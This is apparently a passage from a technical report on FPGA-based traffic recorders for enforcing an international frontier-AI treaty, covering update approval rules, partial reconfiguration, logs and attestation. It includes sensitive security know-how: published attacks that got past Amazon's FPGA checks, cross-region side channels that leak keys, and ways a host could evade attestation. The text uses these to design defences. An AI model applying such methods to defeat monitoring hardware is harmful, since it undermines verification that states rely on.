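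The parties could copy the draft treaty's thirty-day emergency power and let two approvers load a temporary repair, but a bad circuit could do a lot of damage in thirty days. If the repair raised the version counter, the device would have nothing to run once the repair expired. If the repair left the counter unchanged, the host could immediately restart the device with the flawed version.

A simple recorder circuit that everyone had approved in advance would avoid most of this. Two approvers could be allowed to switch devices to that circuit, but not to load anything new. They would not have to reveal the flaw immediately, and A would already know what the replacement did. Switching would help only if the simple circuit did not share the flaw, so the parties would want different engineers to write it.

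### A member leaves

If C withdraws under the three-of-four rule, the other three approvers (A, B and I) can sign a new list of approvers without C. They must also choose a new threshold, because keeping it at three would require all three to agree.

Under unanimity, every update would still need C's signature after C had left the treaty and had no remaining obligations, including the update that removed C's key. The treaty could let the remaining members remove a key without its owner's consent, but they could then override any member's veto by removing its key. To reduce this danger, the treaty could allow removal only after a state had given formal notice of withdrawal, signed with the same key. However, a state that left angrily might refuse to sign the notice, and the others would then be unable to remove its key.

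States sometimes disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the example of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate. Diplomats can leave the question open for decades, but a loader must either count the withdrawing state's key or ignore it.

A host that withdraws can disconnect the recorders on its territory. Enforcement devices could make leaving much harder, because the other approvers could stop signing licences for the host's AI chips. Scher and colleagues mention this option, along with switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leave both out of their draft. They ask instead for 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters from its territory or permanently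 disable them.

Finke recommends only four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up with the leading members. The quickest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members should be free to respond within that time. Finke assumes that members cannot halt one another's AI development by withholding a key.

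If the remaining approvers could refuse to sign updates for a state that has given notice, the notice period might mean little, because they could shut down its chips before it left. With updates that last three months, a state serving four months' notice would need at least one more update before leaving, and a state serving 12 months' notice would need at least three. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and a state that feared a shutdown might begin building unrestricted chips before it gave notice.

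### A disputed tightening

The last case is a disagreement over the rules themselves. Suppose parties B, C and I want to lower the cap on training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^25 because better algorithms have made smaller runs more dangerous. A, which leads in AI, thinks they mainly want to slow it down.

If enforcing devices need all four signatures to accept an update, A can keep the old cap by refusing to sign, as long as the current version remains valid. If A can extend that version alone, the cap stays. If an extension takes three signatures, any two of the other states can refuse and let every chip lock. A has the most chips and would lose the most from a lockdown, so the others might get A to accept the lower cap without persuading it that the cap was justified.

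Under the three-of-four rule, the new cap passes. State A can continue under the old cap until its current version expires, which might take three months, and then has to comply or find a way around the devices. A state that can make its own chips could also start producing them without the enforcing processor. *International Security Applications* predicts that this would happen gradually, which would give the other states time to react.

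With recorders alone, the cap would be a term of the treaty, and the parties would have to settle the dispute through its amendment process. They might not need a new circuit if the existing records could show whether a training run had exceeded the lower cap. A could still break the new rule, but the others would probably find out.

The emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft allows a compromise in which the head of the technical body could lower the cap for thirty days while the governments examined the evidence. After that, either the United States or China could restore the old cap by withholding its approval.

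## Can one part of the chip be changed without the rest?

Disputes over votes and vetoes are hardest to settle when an update replaces the whole circuit, because every approver has to consider what else might have changed. Partial reconfiguration, which changes one region of an FPGA while the rest keeps running, would let the parties set a different approval rule for each region. The regions would still share a power supply and a route for loading files.

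### How a partial update works

Engineers first divide the chip into a static region, which stays unchanged, and one or more reconfigurable regions with fixed boundaries. AMD calls partial reconfiguration "Dynamic Function eXchange". Its *Abstract Shell for Dynamic Function eXchange* (2025) explains that the design software places and routes the static region together with a first circuit for each reconfigurable region, then fits every later circuit to the finished static region. The software produces a full bitstream for the whole chip and a partial bitstream for each circuit that can go into a region. The example in Xilinx's *Dynamic Function eXchange (DFX)* has two reconfigurable regions with four possible circuits each, which makes eight partial bitstreams.

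The chip's configuration memory is divided into frames, the smallest pieces a file can address. In AMD's UltraScale chips, a frame is 93 words of 32 bits, or 372 bytes, according to *Silicon Heist*, a study by Klix, Hahn and colleagues of attacks on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. A bitstream of a billion bits would fill about 336,000 frames. AMD's *Downloading a Partial BIT File* (2025) says a partial bitstream contains little more than frame addresses, the new contents and a checksum.

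In a treaty device, an update would take five steps:

1. The loader checks the approvers' signatures on the partial file.
2. It cuts the region off from the rest of the chip by holding its outputs at safe values and stopping its clocks.
3. It sends the file to a configuration port. This can be an external port on the chip's pins or the internal configuration access port (ICAP), which a circuit inside the chip can use.
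4. The configuration engine overwrites the listed frames while the other regions keep working.
5. A marker at the end of the file shows that the data is complete, and the loader resets the region and reconnects it.

Errors are more dangerous in a partial update than in a full reload. If a full bitstream arrives damaged, the chip never starts the new circuit. AMD's *Partial BIT File Integrity* (2025) warns that a damaged partial file can become active before the chip detects the error, and could harm the chip if left running for long. An optional setting verifies a checksum for each frame before loading it and makes the file 4 to 5 percent larger. These checksums only catch accidental errors, because anyone who alters a file on purpose can calculate new ones.

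### Which chips support it, and how they check partial files

AMD supports partial reconfiguration on nearly all its 7-series chips and on its UltraScale and Versal families. Altera supports it on Stratix 10 and the Agilex families, among others. The chips' built-in checks vary much more than their support for partial reconfiguration.

| Chips | Built-in signature check on partial files |
|---|---|
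| AMD Virtex and Kintex | None, although the chip can check the first full bitstream |
| AMD Zynq UltraScale+ | Available while the chip is running |
| AMD Versal | Firmware can authenticate the file before programming |
| Altera Stratix 10 and Agilex 7 | Optional |

The first row comes from AMD's *System Design for Configuring an FPGA* (2023), which also describes the internal port as trusted. The chip accepts unencrypted partial files through that port even if it started from an encrypted bitstream. AMD's *FPGA Manager Solution* (2025) covers the Zynq chips, AMD's *Dynamic Function eXchange* (2026) covers Versal, and Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2025) covers the Altera chips.

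A missing built-in check matters less if the treaty's own loader counts the signatures and nothing else can reach the port. Where the check runs also matters. On AMD's Alveo accelerator cards, a driver on the server checks the signature before it programs the internal port, according to Xilinx's *Security of Alveo Platform*. In a data centre, that server would belong to the host.

Altera's Agilex 7 chips come closest to region-by-region authority because they let a second owner control one region. But Intel's *Partial Reconfiguration Multi-Authority Support* says the main owner can also sign files for that region, so either owner can change it alone.

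### Dividing up a traffic recorder

In the earlier example, A is the host state, B and C are the other states, and I is the inspectorate. The parties could divide their recorder as follows:

| Part | What it holds | Who must approve a change |
|---|---|---|
| Static region | Loader, approvers' public keys, version counter, the device's signing key, log and clock | All four, followed by a full reload |
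| Packet reader | Logic that finds the packets and reads their headers | A and any two of the others |
| Hashing region | The circuits that hash the traffic | A and any two of the others |
| Parameter table | Settings such as the number of packets per hash | Only the side that the change could hurt, within an agreed range |

The parameter table is ordinary memory, so changing a value does not alter the circuit. Suppose the agreed range is 500 to 5,000 packets per hash and the current setting is 1,000. The loader would require A's signature to lower it to 500, and signatures from two of B, C and I to raise it to 2,000. To stop a new hashing circuit from ignoring the setting, the static region could count the packets itself and release only one hash per batch.

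This arrangement would keep most updates away from the keys and the log. Engineers could repair the packet reader without giving anyone a reason to reopen the loader's design. Changing the static region would take much more work. Each partial file works only with the static design it was built for, so the parties would have to rebuild and reapprove all of them.

Partial updates also shorten the gap in recording. Altera lists a maximum loading rate of 4,000 megabits a second for Agilex 7. At that rate, a billion-bit file takes a quarter of a second to load, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry about 3 gigabytes in that time. A partial update with a file a tenth of that size would take 25 milliseconds, so the recording would miss up to about 300 megabytes. The static region could sign a record of when the gap began and ended, since its clock would still be running.

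The parties could avoid a gap in recording during an update, because the hashing circuits leave enough of the chip free for a second copy of the measuring logic. The old copy could keep recording while the loader wrote the new one to the spare region, and the static region could then switch to the new copy.

When an SRAM chip loses power, its partial updates are erased and it restarts from the full bitstream, which may contain the old circuits. The host could therefore undo a repair by cutting the power. To prevent this, the loader would have to reinstall the current partial files at every start and keep the signing key locked until they were in place.

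### Whoever controls the port

The boundaries between regions exist mainly in the design software. The addresses in a partial file determine where its contents go, and AMD's *Design Revision Checks* says the hardware does not check whether the file is compatible with the running design. Without a filter, a file described as a new packet reader could overwrite the loader.

A circuit with access to the internal port can also read the rest of the chip. Researchers tested this on a Virtex UltraScale+ board with two simulated customers, each in a separate region. One customer's circuit used the port to read the other's encryption key from its flip-flops, although no wire connected the two regions. The reading did not disturb the victim's circuit, so the victim could not detect it.

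Klix and colleagues tested how well a commercial service guards this port. Amazon rents out FPGAs with a fixed section that it controls and a region for the customer's circuit. It checks each design, generates the bitstream itself and monitors the chip's power and temperature. According to AMD's manual, the internal port could not go in a reconfigurable region. The researchers put it there anyway, and their design passed Amazon's checks.

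From there, they could change parts of the chip without passing Amazon's checks and reach an internal version of the debug port, which gives access to the fuses. An attacker could have burned in new keys and locked Amazon out of one of the chip's three sections. Klix and colleagues tested burning in keys, which is permanent, only on their own hardware, but Amazon confirmed that it would have worked on the rented chips. Changing the fuses took seconds, after hundreds of hours spent finding the flaw and developing the attack. Amazon has since blocked the port in customers' designs, and AMD lists 19 affected FPGA models.

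This is strong evidence that a rule in a manual or a design program does not protect a region. A treaty device would need several barriers:

- The approvers should reject any partial file that contains a configuration or debug port.
- The parties should burn the security fuses and lock them before the host has sole access to the device.
- The loader should refuse any frame address outside the region that the signatures cover. Klix and colleagues suggest a similar filter for cloud chips, but warn that it would be expensive to build and could have exploitable bugs.

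Filtering addresses would not be enough by itself, because wires from the static region may pass through a reconfigurable region, and the same frames can then hold settings for both. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2024) describes a finer check, which compares a proposed circuit with a mask showing which bits belong to its region. The design software runs this check before producing the bitstream, on the assumption that everyone trusts the platform's owner. Since no party to a treaty would be trusted in that way, each approver would have to run the comparison itself.

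The chip's layout can also help protect the fixed section. Amazon's FPGAs consist of three pieces of silicon in one package, each with its own configuration engine. The engines form a chain, and each can configure only the pieces after it. The port the researchers used was at the end of the chain, so they could not reach Amazon's fixed section. A treaty designer could put the loader at the start of the chain and the replaceable circuits at the end.

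### Leakage and interference between regions

Even with the port blocked, the regions can affect each other because they share a power network and often clocks, and their wires may run side by side. When one circuit switches many of its elements at once, the supply voltage dips slightly and logic elsewhere on the chip slows down. A circuit in another region can measure that delay. Klix and colleagues cite experiments in which such measurements revealed cryptographic keys, machine-learning models and the models' inputs. In other experiments they cite, a circuit designed to waste power caused calculation errors in neighbouring circuits or shut down the chip.

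In 2018, Ilias Giechaskiel, Kasper Rasmussen and Ken Eguro found that a long wire carrying a 1 slightly speeds up the signal in an unconnected long wire beside it. Their receiving circuit used this effect to read the first wire correctly more than 99 percent of the time, even when the value lasted only 82 microseconds. This leak carried up to 6 kilobits a second. They found the effect in three generations of Xilinx chips.

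At that speed, a 256-bit signing key would cross between regions in about 43 milliseconds, and a host that stole it could forge the recorder's entries. In the other direction, a hidden channel could carry about 65 megabytes of the host's data a day into a region that is not supposed to receive it. The rate is for two circuits built to communicate, so eavesdropping on an honest circuit would usually be harder. But a dishonest approver might try to install such a pair by hiding a sender in one update and a receiver in another.

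Designers can leave a strip of unused logic between regions. A reference design from Xilinx (2021) isolates modules in two reconfigurable regions and another in the static region. These gaps protect against stray connections and should greatly reduce leakage between neighbouring wires. The regions still share a power supply, and the gaps do not restrict the configuration port, which reaches the frames through a separate path.

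An active fence is a band of circuits that generates electrical noise between two regions. In 2019, Jonas Krautter and colleagues tested one on a Lattice ECP5 chip running AES encryption and found that an attacker needed about a hundred times as many measurements to recover the key. But a recorder signs entries all day for years, so an attacker could still have time to collect them. If eavesdropping took an hour without the fence, it would take about four days with it.

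Cloud companies also screen designs for circuits that waste power and stop the clock if a chip overheats. Klix and colleagues report that earlier researchers got power-wasting circuits past Amazon's protections, some of which could permanently damage the hardware. Klix and colleagues know of no major cloud company that lets different customers share one FPGA at the same time. Treaty parties would have even less reason to rely on isolation inside a chip, because their adversaries are states.

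### Why the parties must approve the combination

A partial file that is harmless with the circuits now on the chip can become harmful when another circuit changes. Suppose version 2 of the packet reader marks malformed packets with a 1, and the current hashing circuit ignores the mark. A later hashing circuit treats a 1 as the mark of an empty packet and skips any packet that has it. Each circuit passes its own review, but together they leave every malformed packet unrecorded, so the host can hide traffic in malformed packets.

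The number of possible arrangements grows faster than the number of files. Two regions with four circuits each need eight partial files, which can form 16 arrangements. With three regions, 12 files can form 64. AMD's *Generating Partial Bitstreams from Full Configurations* (2025) describes a method that builds each circuit separately, without producing every full arrangement. Under that method, two approved circuits might run together for the first time inside a working recorder.

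Existing compatibility checks can help keep a partial file out of a design it was not made for, but they don't show whether two compatible circuits are safe together. AMD suggests adding an identifier to each partial file so that the loader can reject a mismatch. Altera's firmware checks compatibility by default, according to Intel's *Partial Reconfiguration Bitstream Compatibility Checking*. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (Carelli, Basile and colleagues, 2019) describes a loader for circuits from several companies that do not trust each other. The loader mainly protects each company's file from copying and alteration, and its design assumes that the hardware itself resists side-channel attacks.

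The approvers should therefore sign a manifest that lists the hash of the static design, the hash of the file for each region and the permitted range for each setting. The loader would refuse any configuration that doesn't match a signed manifest. Before signing, each approver could combine the parts into one complete design and compare it with the source, as it would for a full bitstream.

If an update changes two regions, the loader has to fill them one after the other. For a moment, the chip holds, for example, the new packet reader and the old hashing circuit, a combination that the states may not have approved. Both regions should stay inactive until the whole update is loaded.

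Tests on a few sample devices would not be enough either. Altera's *Why are there functional failures after partial reconfiguration* describes a fault in several versions of its design software that made circuits fail after a partial update. The fault affected only some designs and some individual chips, so a file that worked in the approvers' laboratory could still have failed in a data centre. Each recorder would therefore need a self-test after every update.

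These requirements remove much of the political advantage of separate regions. A group with authority over one region could not change its circuit alone, because the other groups would have to approve each new combination of circuits. The lighter procedure would be safe only for changes to settings, and only if the approvers had already reviewed the full range of those settings with the circuits in use.

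### A full reload or a second chip

A full reload is easier to approve than a partial one. The parties review one file with one hash, no unexpected combination of parts can arise, and the chip does not start from a damaged file. However, a full reload leaves a longer gap in recording, during which the chip's reconfigurable logic cannot keep a log. The loader and keys would also have to sit outside that logic, for example in one of the chip's built-in processors.

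The parties could use two chips, a small one for the keys, clock and log and a large one for the measuring logic. They could then reload the large chip completely while the small one recorded the gap. Even a malicious measuring circuit with full control of its own configuration port could not reach the keys through it. The wires between the chips would need protection inside a sealed enclosure, as with a separate loader chip.

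Separate chips can still leak information if they share a power supply. In 2020, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer sent signals between two independent FPGA boards through their shared power supply unit. The two chips in a recorder should therefore have separate, filtered supplies.

The extra hardware would not be a serious expense, since second chips for the 150 recorders in Cankaya's estimate would cost $600,000 even at $4,000 each. For rival states, two chips with full reloads look like the safer choice. Partial reconfiguration would be worth the extra review mainly if the parties could not accept a quarter-second gap and had no spare measuring chip to cover it.

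## How can each party check which bitstream was loaded, and when?

In the two-chip design, the small chip keeps a log while the large one reloads. Rival states can use that log only if each can check it without trusting the others or the host that has the chip in its building.

The parties have to distinguish the file the approvers accepted, the file the loader installed, and the circuit the chip is running now.

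| Record | Who makes it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: the manifest and its signatures | The approvers | Whether any device installed the file |
| Installation: an entry in the device's log | The loader | Whether the circuit has changed since |
| Attestation: a signed answer to a challenge | The device | What the chip ran before and after the answer |

If the approvers have signed version 8 but a recorder's log ends with version 7, the host has not installed the repair. If the log shows version 8 but the chip holds a different circuit, someone has probably reached the configuration memory without using the loader.

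### A log that exposes missing entries

The loader should write an entry whenever it installs or refuses a bitstream, starts after a power cut, or changes a setting or the list of approvers. Each entry would contain:

- the device's identity and the entry's number
- the time, and how often the device has started
- the event, such as an installation or a refusal
- the hashes of the manifest and the bitstream
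- the approvers whose signatures passed the check
- the hash of the previous entry
- the device's signature over everything above

Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so the entries form a hash chain. In a toy example, a small number stands for each entry's contents. The toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds that number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Event | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
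|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loader installs version 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | Device restarts after 40 minutes without power | 25 | 7 | 95 |
| 3 | Loader installs version 8 | 8 | 95 | 85 |

If the host deletes entry 2 to hide the power cut, entry 3 still gives the previous hash as 95, while entry 1 has the hash 7. The host could change the 95 to 7 and recalculate the last hash as 78, but it could not sign the changed entry because it does not have the device's key. Anyone who had noted the original last hash, 85, would also see that it no longer matches.

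The chain alone does not show whether its latest entries have been deleted. If the host deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Someone who stole the device's signing key could even rewrite the whole log. Another party can detect either change if it already holds the latest hash, so the device should send that hash out regularly. With a real hash function, the hash is 32 bytes long and commits the device to every entry up to that point.

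### Proofs for a long log

Checking a hash chain means recalculating every entry's hash, which becomes slow when many devices keep long logs. A transparency log uses a Merkle tree instead. It hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries.

| Hash | What it combines |
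|---|---|
| g | Entries 1 and 2 |
| h | Entries 3 and 4 |
| i | Entries 5 and 6 |
| j | Entry 7 alone |
| k | g and h |
| l | i and j |
| Root | k and l |

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 4, the log's operator supplies g, l and the hash of entry 3. The checker hashes entry 4, combines it with the hash of entry 3 to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the tree. In a log with a million entries, the proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

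A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changing its older entries. Suppose state B saved the root when the log had six entries, which combined k and i. The operator supplies i, j and k. State B checks that k and i still give the old root, then combines i and j to get l, and k and l to get the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries, B could not have obtained the old root.

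The parties could keep all their approvals in one shared log of this kind, while each recorder would keep its own log of installations. Mih (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which the producer of the entries also keeps the log and regularly sends signed roots to outsiders, who check that each root is consistent with the previous one.

### Evidence from websites and phones

Transparency logs already protect web browsing. A certificate authority vouches for a website's public key, and a false certificate can help an attacker impersonate the site. All major browsers support certificate transparency, under which authorities must publish their certificates in logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reports that these logs helped expose several certificates that the company Symantec should not have issued.

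The system has a weakness that a treaty should avoid. When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, typically within 24 hours. Browsers usually require promises from two logs, but no browser that Treitz examined checks for itself that the operators kept them. A dishonest operator could therefore promise to add a certificate and then leave it out, hiding it from anyone watching the log.

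Treitz used an automated prover to determine when the system identifies everyone responsible for a false certificate without blaming anyone innocent. The basic version does so only if the logs are honest. Chrome users can choose to send a sample of the promises they receive to Google, which checks whether the certificates are in the logs. Treitz proves that this auditing removes the need for honest logs, but that having users compare roots does not. Comparing roots can reveal two different histories, but not an entry missing from both.

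A treaty loader should require an inclusion proof, which shows that a bitstream is in the log, before installing it. Browsers avoid this check partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. That concern doesn't apply to a treaty, because the parties already know which bitstreams they have approved. A day's delay would also matter little after a thirty-day review.

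Phone makers have applied the same idea to firmware. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) describes a log that lets Pixel owners confirm that Google officially released their phone's software. Most owners will never need to check, and Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* says that third parties continually run the consistency proofs. A log design for Android firmware puts the inclusion proof inside the software image. These systems provide good evidence that logging works for software updates, but they have one publisher and do not have to settle disputes between governments.

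Some chips can check a file's signature but not whether the file is in a log. Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* suggests keeping the signing key in a hardware module that signs a file only after verifying that the log contains it. The parties could sign the joint loader with such a module, so that the chip's built-in signature check would reject any loader missing from the log.

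### Witnesses against a double history

A dishonest operator could keep two trees and show one to A and the other to B. Both states' consistency proofs would pass because each tree would only grow. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent it, so users have to trust the log's operator.

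Witnesses address this problem. A witness is a server, run independently of the log, that signs a new root only after comparing it with the last root it signed. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies the steps:

1. The operator sends the previous size of the tree, the new root and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof. It refuses to sign a second root for a tree of the same size.
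3. If everything matches, the witness saves the new root and returns a signature that includes the time.

The witness has to check and save in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could make it return to an older root. Restoring a witness from a backup could have the same effect.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) added joint witness signatures to Google's certificate log software so that witnesses could check a root before anyone relied on it. The researchers warned that signing every entry separately might take too much communication. A treaty log would have so few entries that this should not matter.

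The number of witness signatures the loader requires affects whether the operator can show different witnesses different trees without being caught. Suppose A, B, C and I each run a witness, and the loader accepts any root with two signatures. The operator could show one tree to A and B and another to C and I, and all four would sign in good faith. If the loader requires three signatures, any two groups of three share at least 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 members, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both trees. Their signatures on conflicting roots would prove cheating. Requiring all four signatures would be stricter, but any one witness could then block every update.

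An operator could also show a state an old tree that lacks the newest entries. The witness protocol does not yet specify how to protect people monitoring a log from this. For a treaty, each state could reject any root whose witness signatures are more than a day old.

### An approver who signs two conflicting versions

If the loader accepted an approval or extension only with proof that it was in the shared log, publication would also expose a secret extension of an old version. Suppose A signs version 8, which replaces version 7 from 1 March, and then extends version 7 until June. A's devices would reject the extension unless A published it. If A did publish it, B, C and I would find two statements signed by A that cover the same period.

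Anyone with State A's public key could verify the conflict, and A could not remove either statement without breaking the log's consistency. A might say that a thief had used its key, but it would then have to replace the key and explain why it had not reported a signature it did not recognise.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that transparency makes signers accountable but does not prevent dishonest signing. Signers are held accountable only if someone reads the log, and Treitz considers a dishonest monitor that finds a false certificate and does nothing. Each state should therefore run its own monitor, which could compare dates and device lists automatically. The treaty would also have to define what counts as a conflict, since different types of recorder may legitimately run different versions.

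### Asking the chip what it is running

The inspecting side checks what a recorder is running by sending it a nonce, a random number used only once. The device hashes its configuration together with the nonce and signs the result. The inspecting side then computes the same hash from the approved file and compares the two hashes. The host cannot replay an earlier valid answer, because each challenge contains a different nonce.

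Some designs measure only the bitstream file. In *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (2025), the device returns a checksum of the encrypted bitstream, and a server releases the decryption key only if the checksum is correct. The checksum confirms that the right file arrived, but not that the same circuit is still running an hour later. *Building Your Own Trusted Execution Environments Using FPGA* (2022) measures the bitstream, firmware and input data before a program runs, then takes another measurement afterwards to protect the output. A recorder could similarly measure itself before and after each batch of records.

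Readback measures the circuit more directly, by copying the configuration memory out of the chip. *GRACIDIT* (2026), a study of wire delays in AMD's UltraScale+ chips, used it to confirm that the intended configuration had loaded. Approvers would compare the copy with the intended configuration, skipping the places listed in a mask file that the design software produces. They would need to review the mask as carefully as the bitstream, since an attacker might hide something in a place that nobody compares. Encrypting a bitstream disables readback on these chips, so the parties would have to leave theirs unencrypted.

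Readback uses the same ports an attacker would want, so in a two-chip device, the small chip could be the only part connected to the large chip's port. The small chip would read the large chip's configuration, hash it inside the enclosure and release only the hash. At 32 bits per clock cycle and 100 million cycles a second, reading a billion bits would take about a third of a second.

Vliegen, Rabbani and colleagues, in *SACHa*, developed a way for a single FPGA to attest to its own configuration. A patent on the same approach, *Configurable hardware device* (2023), puts the checking in the chip's static region. The procedure has four steps:

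1. The verifier sends a bitstream that fills all the changeable configuration memory, including parts the circuit does not need. This overwrites anything hidden there.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, which the chip stores in a separate region.
3. The static region reads back the entire configuration, including its own, and computes a checksum with a secret key.
4. The verifier calculates the same checksum and compares.

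The method assumes that a doctored chip has nowhere else to store a copy of the approved configuration, since with a copy it could still give the right answer. The outside memory that holds the static region is deliberately too small for the whole file. The patent notes that on commercial boards, changing that memory means disconnecting it and attaching it to a programming device. A host with the FPGA in its own building could do that, or add a larger memory, unless a sealed enclosure prevented it.

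The chip can derive its secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, which makes the key hard to copy. But the verifier must know the key too, so if B were the verifier, it could forge the chip's answers and fabricate evidence against A. A treaty device should therefore sign its answers with a private key that no state holds. Who vouches for that key also matters. Intel's SGX makes Intel the root of trust, while Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019) built a comparable secure processor on a Zynq UltraScale+ with a flexible root of trust.

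A party can also check the circuit's behaviour without reading the memory. In *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices*, Usama, Aman and Sikdar start the circuit in a chosen state, give it a series of inputs, and compare its outputs and timing with the expected ones. This needs less computing than hashing the whole configuration, but it might miss a hidden function that responds only to one rare packet. The researchers also assume that nobody can alter the region that runs the tests.

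### What a compromised loader can hide

A compromised loader can report the expected hash no matter which circuit the chip is running. If it only has to sign the nonce and the approved file's hash, it can store the 32-byte hash and reuse it. If it has to hash the whole file with each nonce, it needs a copy of the file, about 125 megabytes, which the host could supply on a hidden memory chip. A better attestation protocol cannot fully solve this problem, because the suspect loader still produces the answer.

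The parties therefore need evidence from outside the loader. They could send test traffic through the cable and compare the recorder's hashes with their own, although a doctored device might behave properly during a test. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests passing everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. In a recorder, each processor could read the configuration separately, and the two would have to report the same hash.

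Inspectors could also take some devices apart. *International Security Applications* proposes extensive tests on one finished device in a thousand, which would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored devices. A data centre with about 150 recorders would need to test a much larger share. If the host had doctored 15 of them, dismantling 15 at random would find at least one doctored recorder about 81 percent of the time. If it had doctored only one, the chance would be 10 percent.

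### How often to check

If the part that answers is honest, random checks can catch a circuit that someone loads for a short time by another route. Suppose a false bitstream runs for ten minutes a day, and 24 checks come at independent random times. A day has 1,440 minutes, so each check has a 1 in 144 chance of landing in those ten minutes. The chance of at least one hit is

1 − (143/144)^24 ≈ 15 percent

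After 30 days and 720 checks, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (143/144)^720, or about 99 percent. A covert adversary that needed to cheat every day would probably find this risk unacceptable.

A single theft is much harder to catch. If a false bitstream ran only once, for the 90 seconds needed to send out a large model, the same 24 checks would have about a 2.5 percent chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 2,900 random checks a day, or one every 30 seconds on average. Checks at fixed times would be worse, since the host could restore the approved circuit just before each one.

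These figures also assume that nobody can delay or fake a check. Reloading the approved file could take as little as a quarter of a second, so a host that delayed each challenge that long might pass every time. An inspector abroad could not reliably detect such a short delay, because the connection also adds delays. It would be safer for the small chip inside the enclosure to choose the check times and log the results. The host and the inspecting side could each contribute a secret random number in advance, so that neither could predict the schedule.

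### Clocks, power cuts and full memories

Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for FlexHEG, because some guarantees depend on time. If the device's clock relied on the data centre's network or a satellite signal, the host could feed it a false time. A quartz clock inside the device, with a typical error of 20 parts per million, would drift by about 1.7 seconds a day, or ten and a half minutes a year. Inspectors could correct this drift on their visits.

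The parties can use witness signatures to check when a log entry was written without relying on this clock. If the entry contains a root that the witnesses signed at 10:00, the device must have written the entry after 10:00. If the witnesses then sign another root at 11:00 that covers the entry, the entry must have existed by then. The host could widen this interval by delaying messages, but it could not move the entry outside it.

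Power cuts leave a gap in the evidence. The device could write a short log entry every minute, which would show to within a minute when the power failed. The log would not show what passed through the cable during the outage, which could be 7.5 terabytes in ten minutes. The enclosure could therefore include a switch that cuts the link whenever the recorder has no power. A host that cut the power would then lose its connection, which should discourage deliberate outages but would make accidental ones more disruptive.

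The host might also try to fill the log's memory by restarting the device repeatedly. The device would then have to either overwrite its oldest entries, which would erase evidence, or leave later events unrecorded. Ordinary use is not a problem, since one entry a minute, at about 4,000 bytes including a quantum-resistant signature, takes up 2.1 gigabytes a year. The device should erase an entry only after the inspecting side has confirmed receiving it and the witnesses have signed a root that covers it. If the memory still filled up, the device could cut the link until an inspector arrived.

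Some sites may allow no outside connections. An inspector could bring an update on a memory card with the manifest, an inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures, and the loader could check all of these offline. Sigsum, another log design, also lets users require logging without extra network connections. The inspector would leave with the device's latest root and the results of its random checks. The calculation above would still apply, but nobody would learn of a failed check until the next visit. The loader also would have no access to entries added to the shared log after the inspector left, so it would depend on the approvals' expiry dates.

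### What the log could reveal

The inspecting side needs enough detail to check the device, but some of that detail could expose the host's work.

| Information | What it could reveal | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readback | Pieces of traffic or keys held in the circuit | Release only a hash of the masked configuration |
| Number of traffic records | When the data centre is busy | Send records in batches of fixed size at fixed times |
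| Temperature and voltage | How hard nearby equipment is working | Report only whether a limit was exceeded |
| Device locations | The layout of the network | Use code numbers and keep the list confidential |
| Version on each device | Which recorders still have a known flaw | Show it only to the inspecting side |

Hashing does little to hide a field with few possible values, because anyone can hash each possible value and compare the results. The device should therefore add a secret random value before hashing, and reveal the random value only if the inspecting side challenges the entry. Birkholz and colleagues allow a log to hold only hashes, but warn that the pattern of entries could still reveal when people built, signed and uploaded files.

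Approvals could go in a log that every member can read, since members already know the bitstreams. Fewer parties should be able to read the installation logs. Outside witnesses need to see only the roots and consistency proofs, which consist of hashes.

### When the records disagree

A mismatch does not always mean that someone cheated. Radiation can occasionally flip a configuration bit, which is a known problem in spacecraft, and one flipped bit is enough to change the hash. The inspectors could handle a mismatch as follows:

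1. They ask the host to leave the power on, because an SRAM chip would lose the evidence.
2. With the host present, they send a new nonce and keep the signed answer.
3. If the mismatch remains, the device compares the configuration frame by frame and reports which frames differ. One wrong bit suggests an accident, while hundreds of altered frames suggest a different circuit.
4. They check the device's log against the roots that the witnesses hold, looking for missing entries or a second history.
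5. Both sides seal the device and install a spare. They then examine the original together in a laboratory that they agreed on in advance.

The third step relies on the suspect device, so its result can guide the investigation but cannot clear the host of suspicion. Until the laboratory reports its findings, the inspecting side could treat traffic since the last successful check as unrecorded and ask for other evidence, such as power readings.

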